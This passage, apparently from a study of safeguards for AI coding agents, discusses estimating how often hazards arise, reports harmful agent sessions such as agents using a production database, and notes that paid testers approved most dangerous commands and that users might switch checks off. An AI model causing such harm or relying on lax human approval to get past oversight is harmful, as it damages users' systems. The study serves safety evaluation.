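An experiment can estimate the difference in risk, but deployment records are needed to estimate how often the hazard occurs. Suppose a warning lowers the risk of harm from 50% to 10% when a project's tests use the production database. The warning prevents 40 harms per million sessions if this happens in one session in 10,000, and 400 if it happens in one in 1,000. Counting such sessions needs no comparison group, so confounding is not a problem, but recognizing them is harder. In a review of 164 harmful sessions, a tool output had shown the hazard before the harm in only 64. In the other 100, an analyst reading the agent's log up to the harm might not have known anything was wrong.

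Simulations also leave out how people behave. In 135 ROGUE-AI sessions, a simulated user had to confirm actions and approved only what the task called for, and none of the sessions ended in harm. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The simulation therefore measures the value of an ideal reviewer, which may be far from the value of a real one. It also can't show whether people would keep the safeguard on. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished the task in 7 of 27 sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without any defense. A real user might respond to the lower completion rate by writing a broad permission rule or switching to a mode with no checks.

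Short sandbox runs can't measure effects on users' habits, which build up over weeks, or damage that comes to light only after a run has ended. A company could still study both with a trial that randomizes whole accounts. If it can't run one, it has to use its telemetry and deal with confounding. Step-level experiments, such as randomly assigning extra review to low-risk actions, could at least give it a benchmark for that analysis, as finished drug trials did for analyses of insurance claims.
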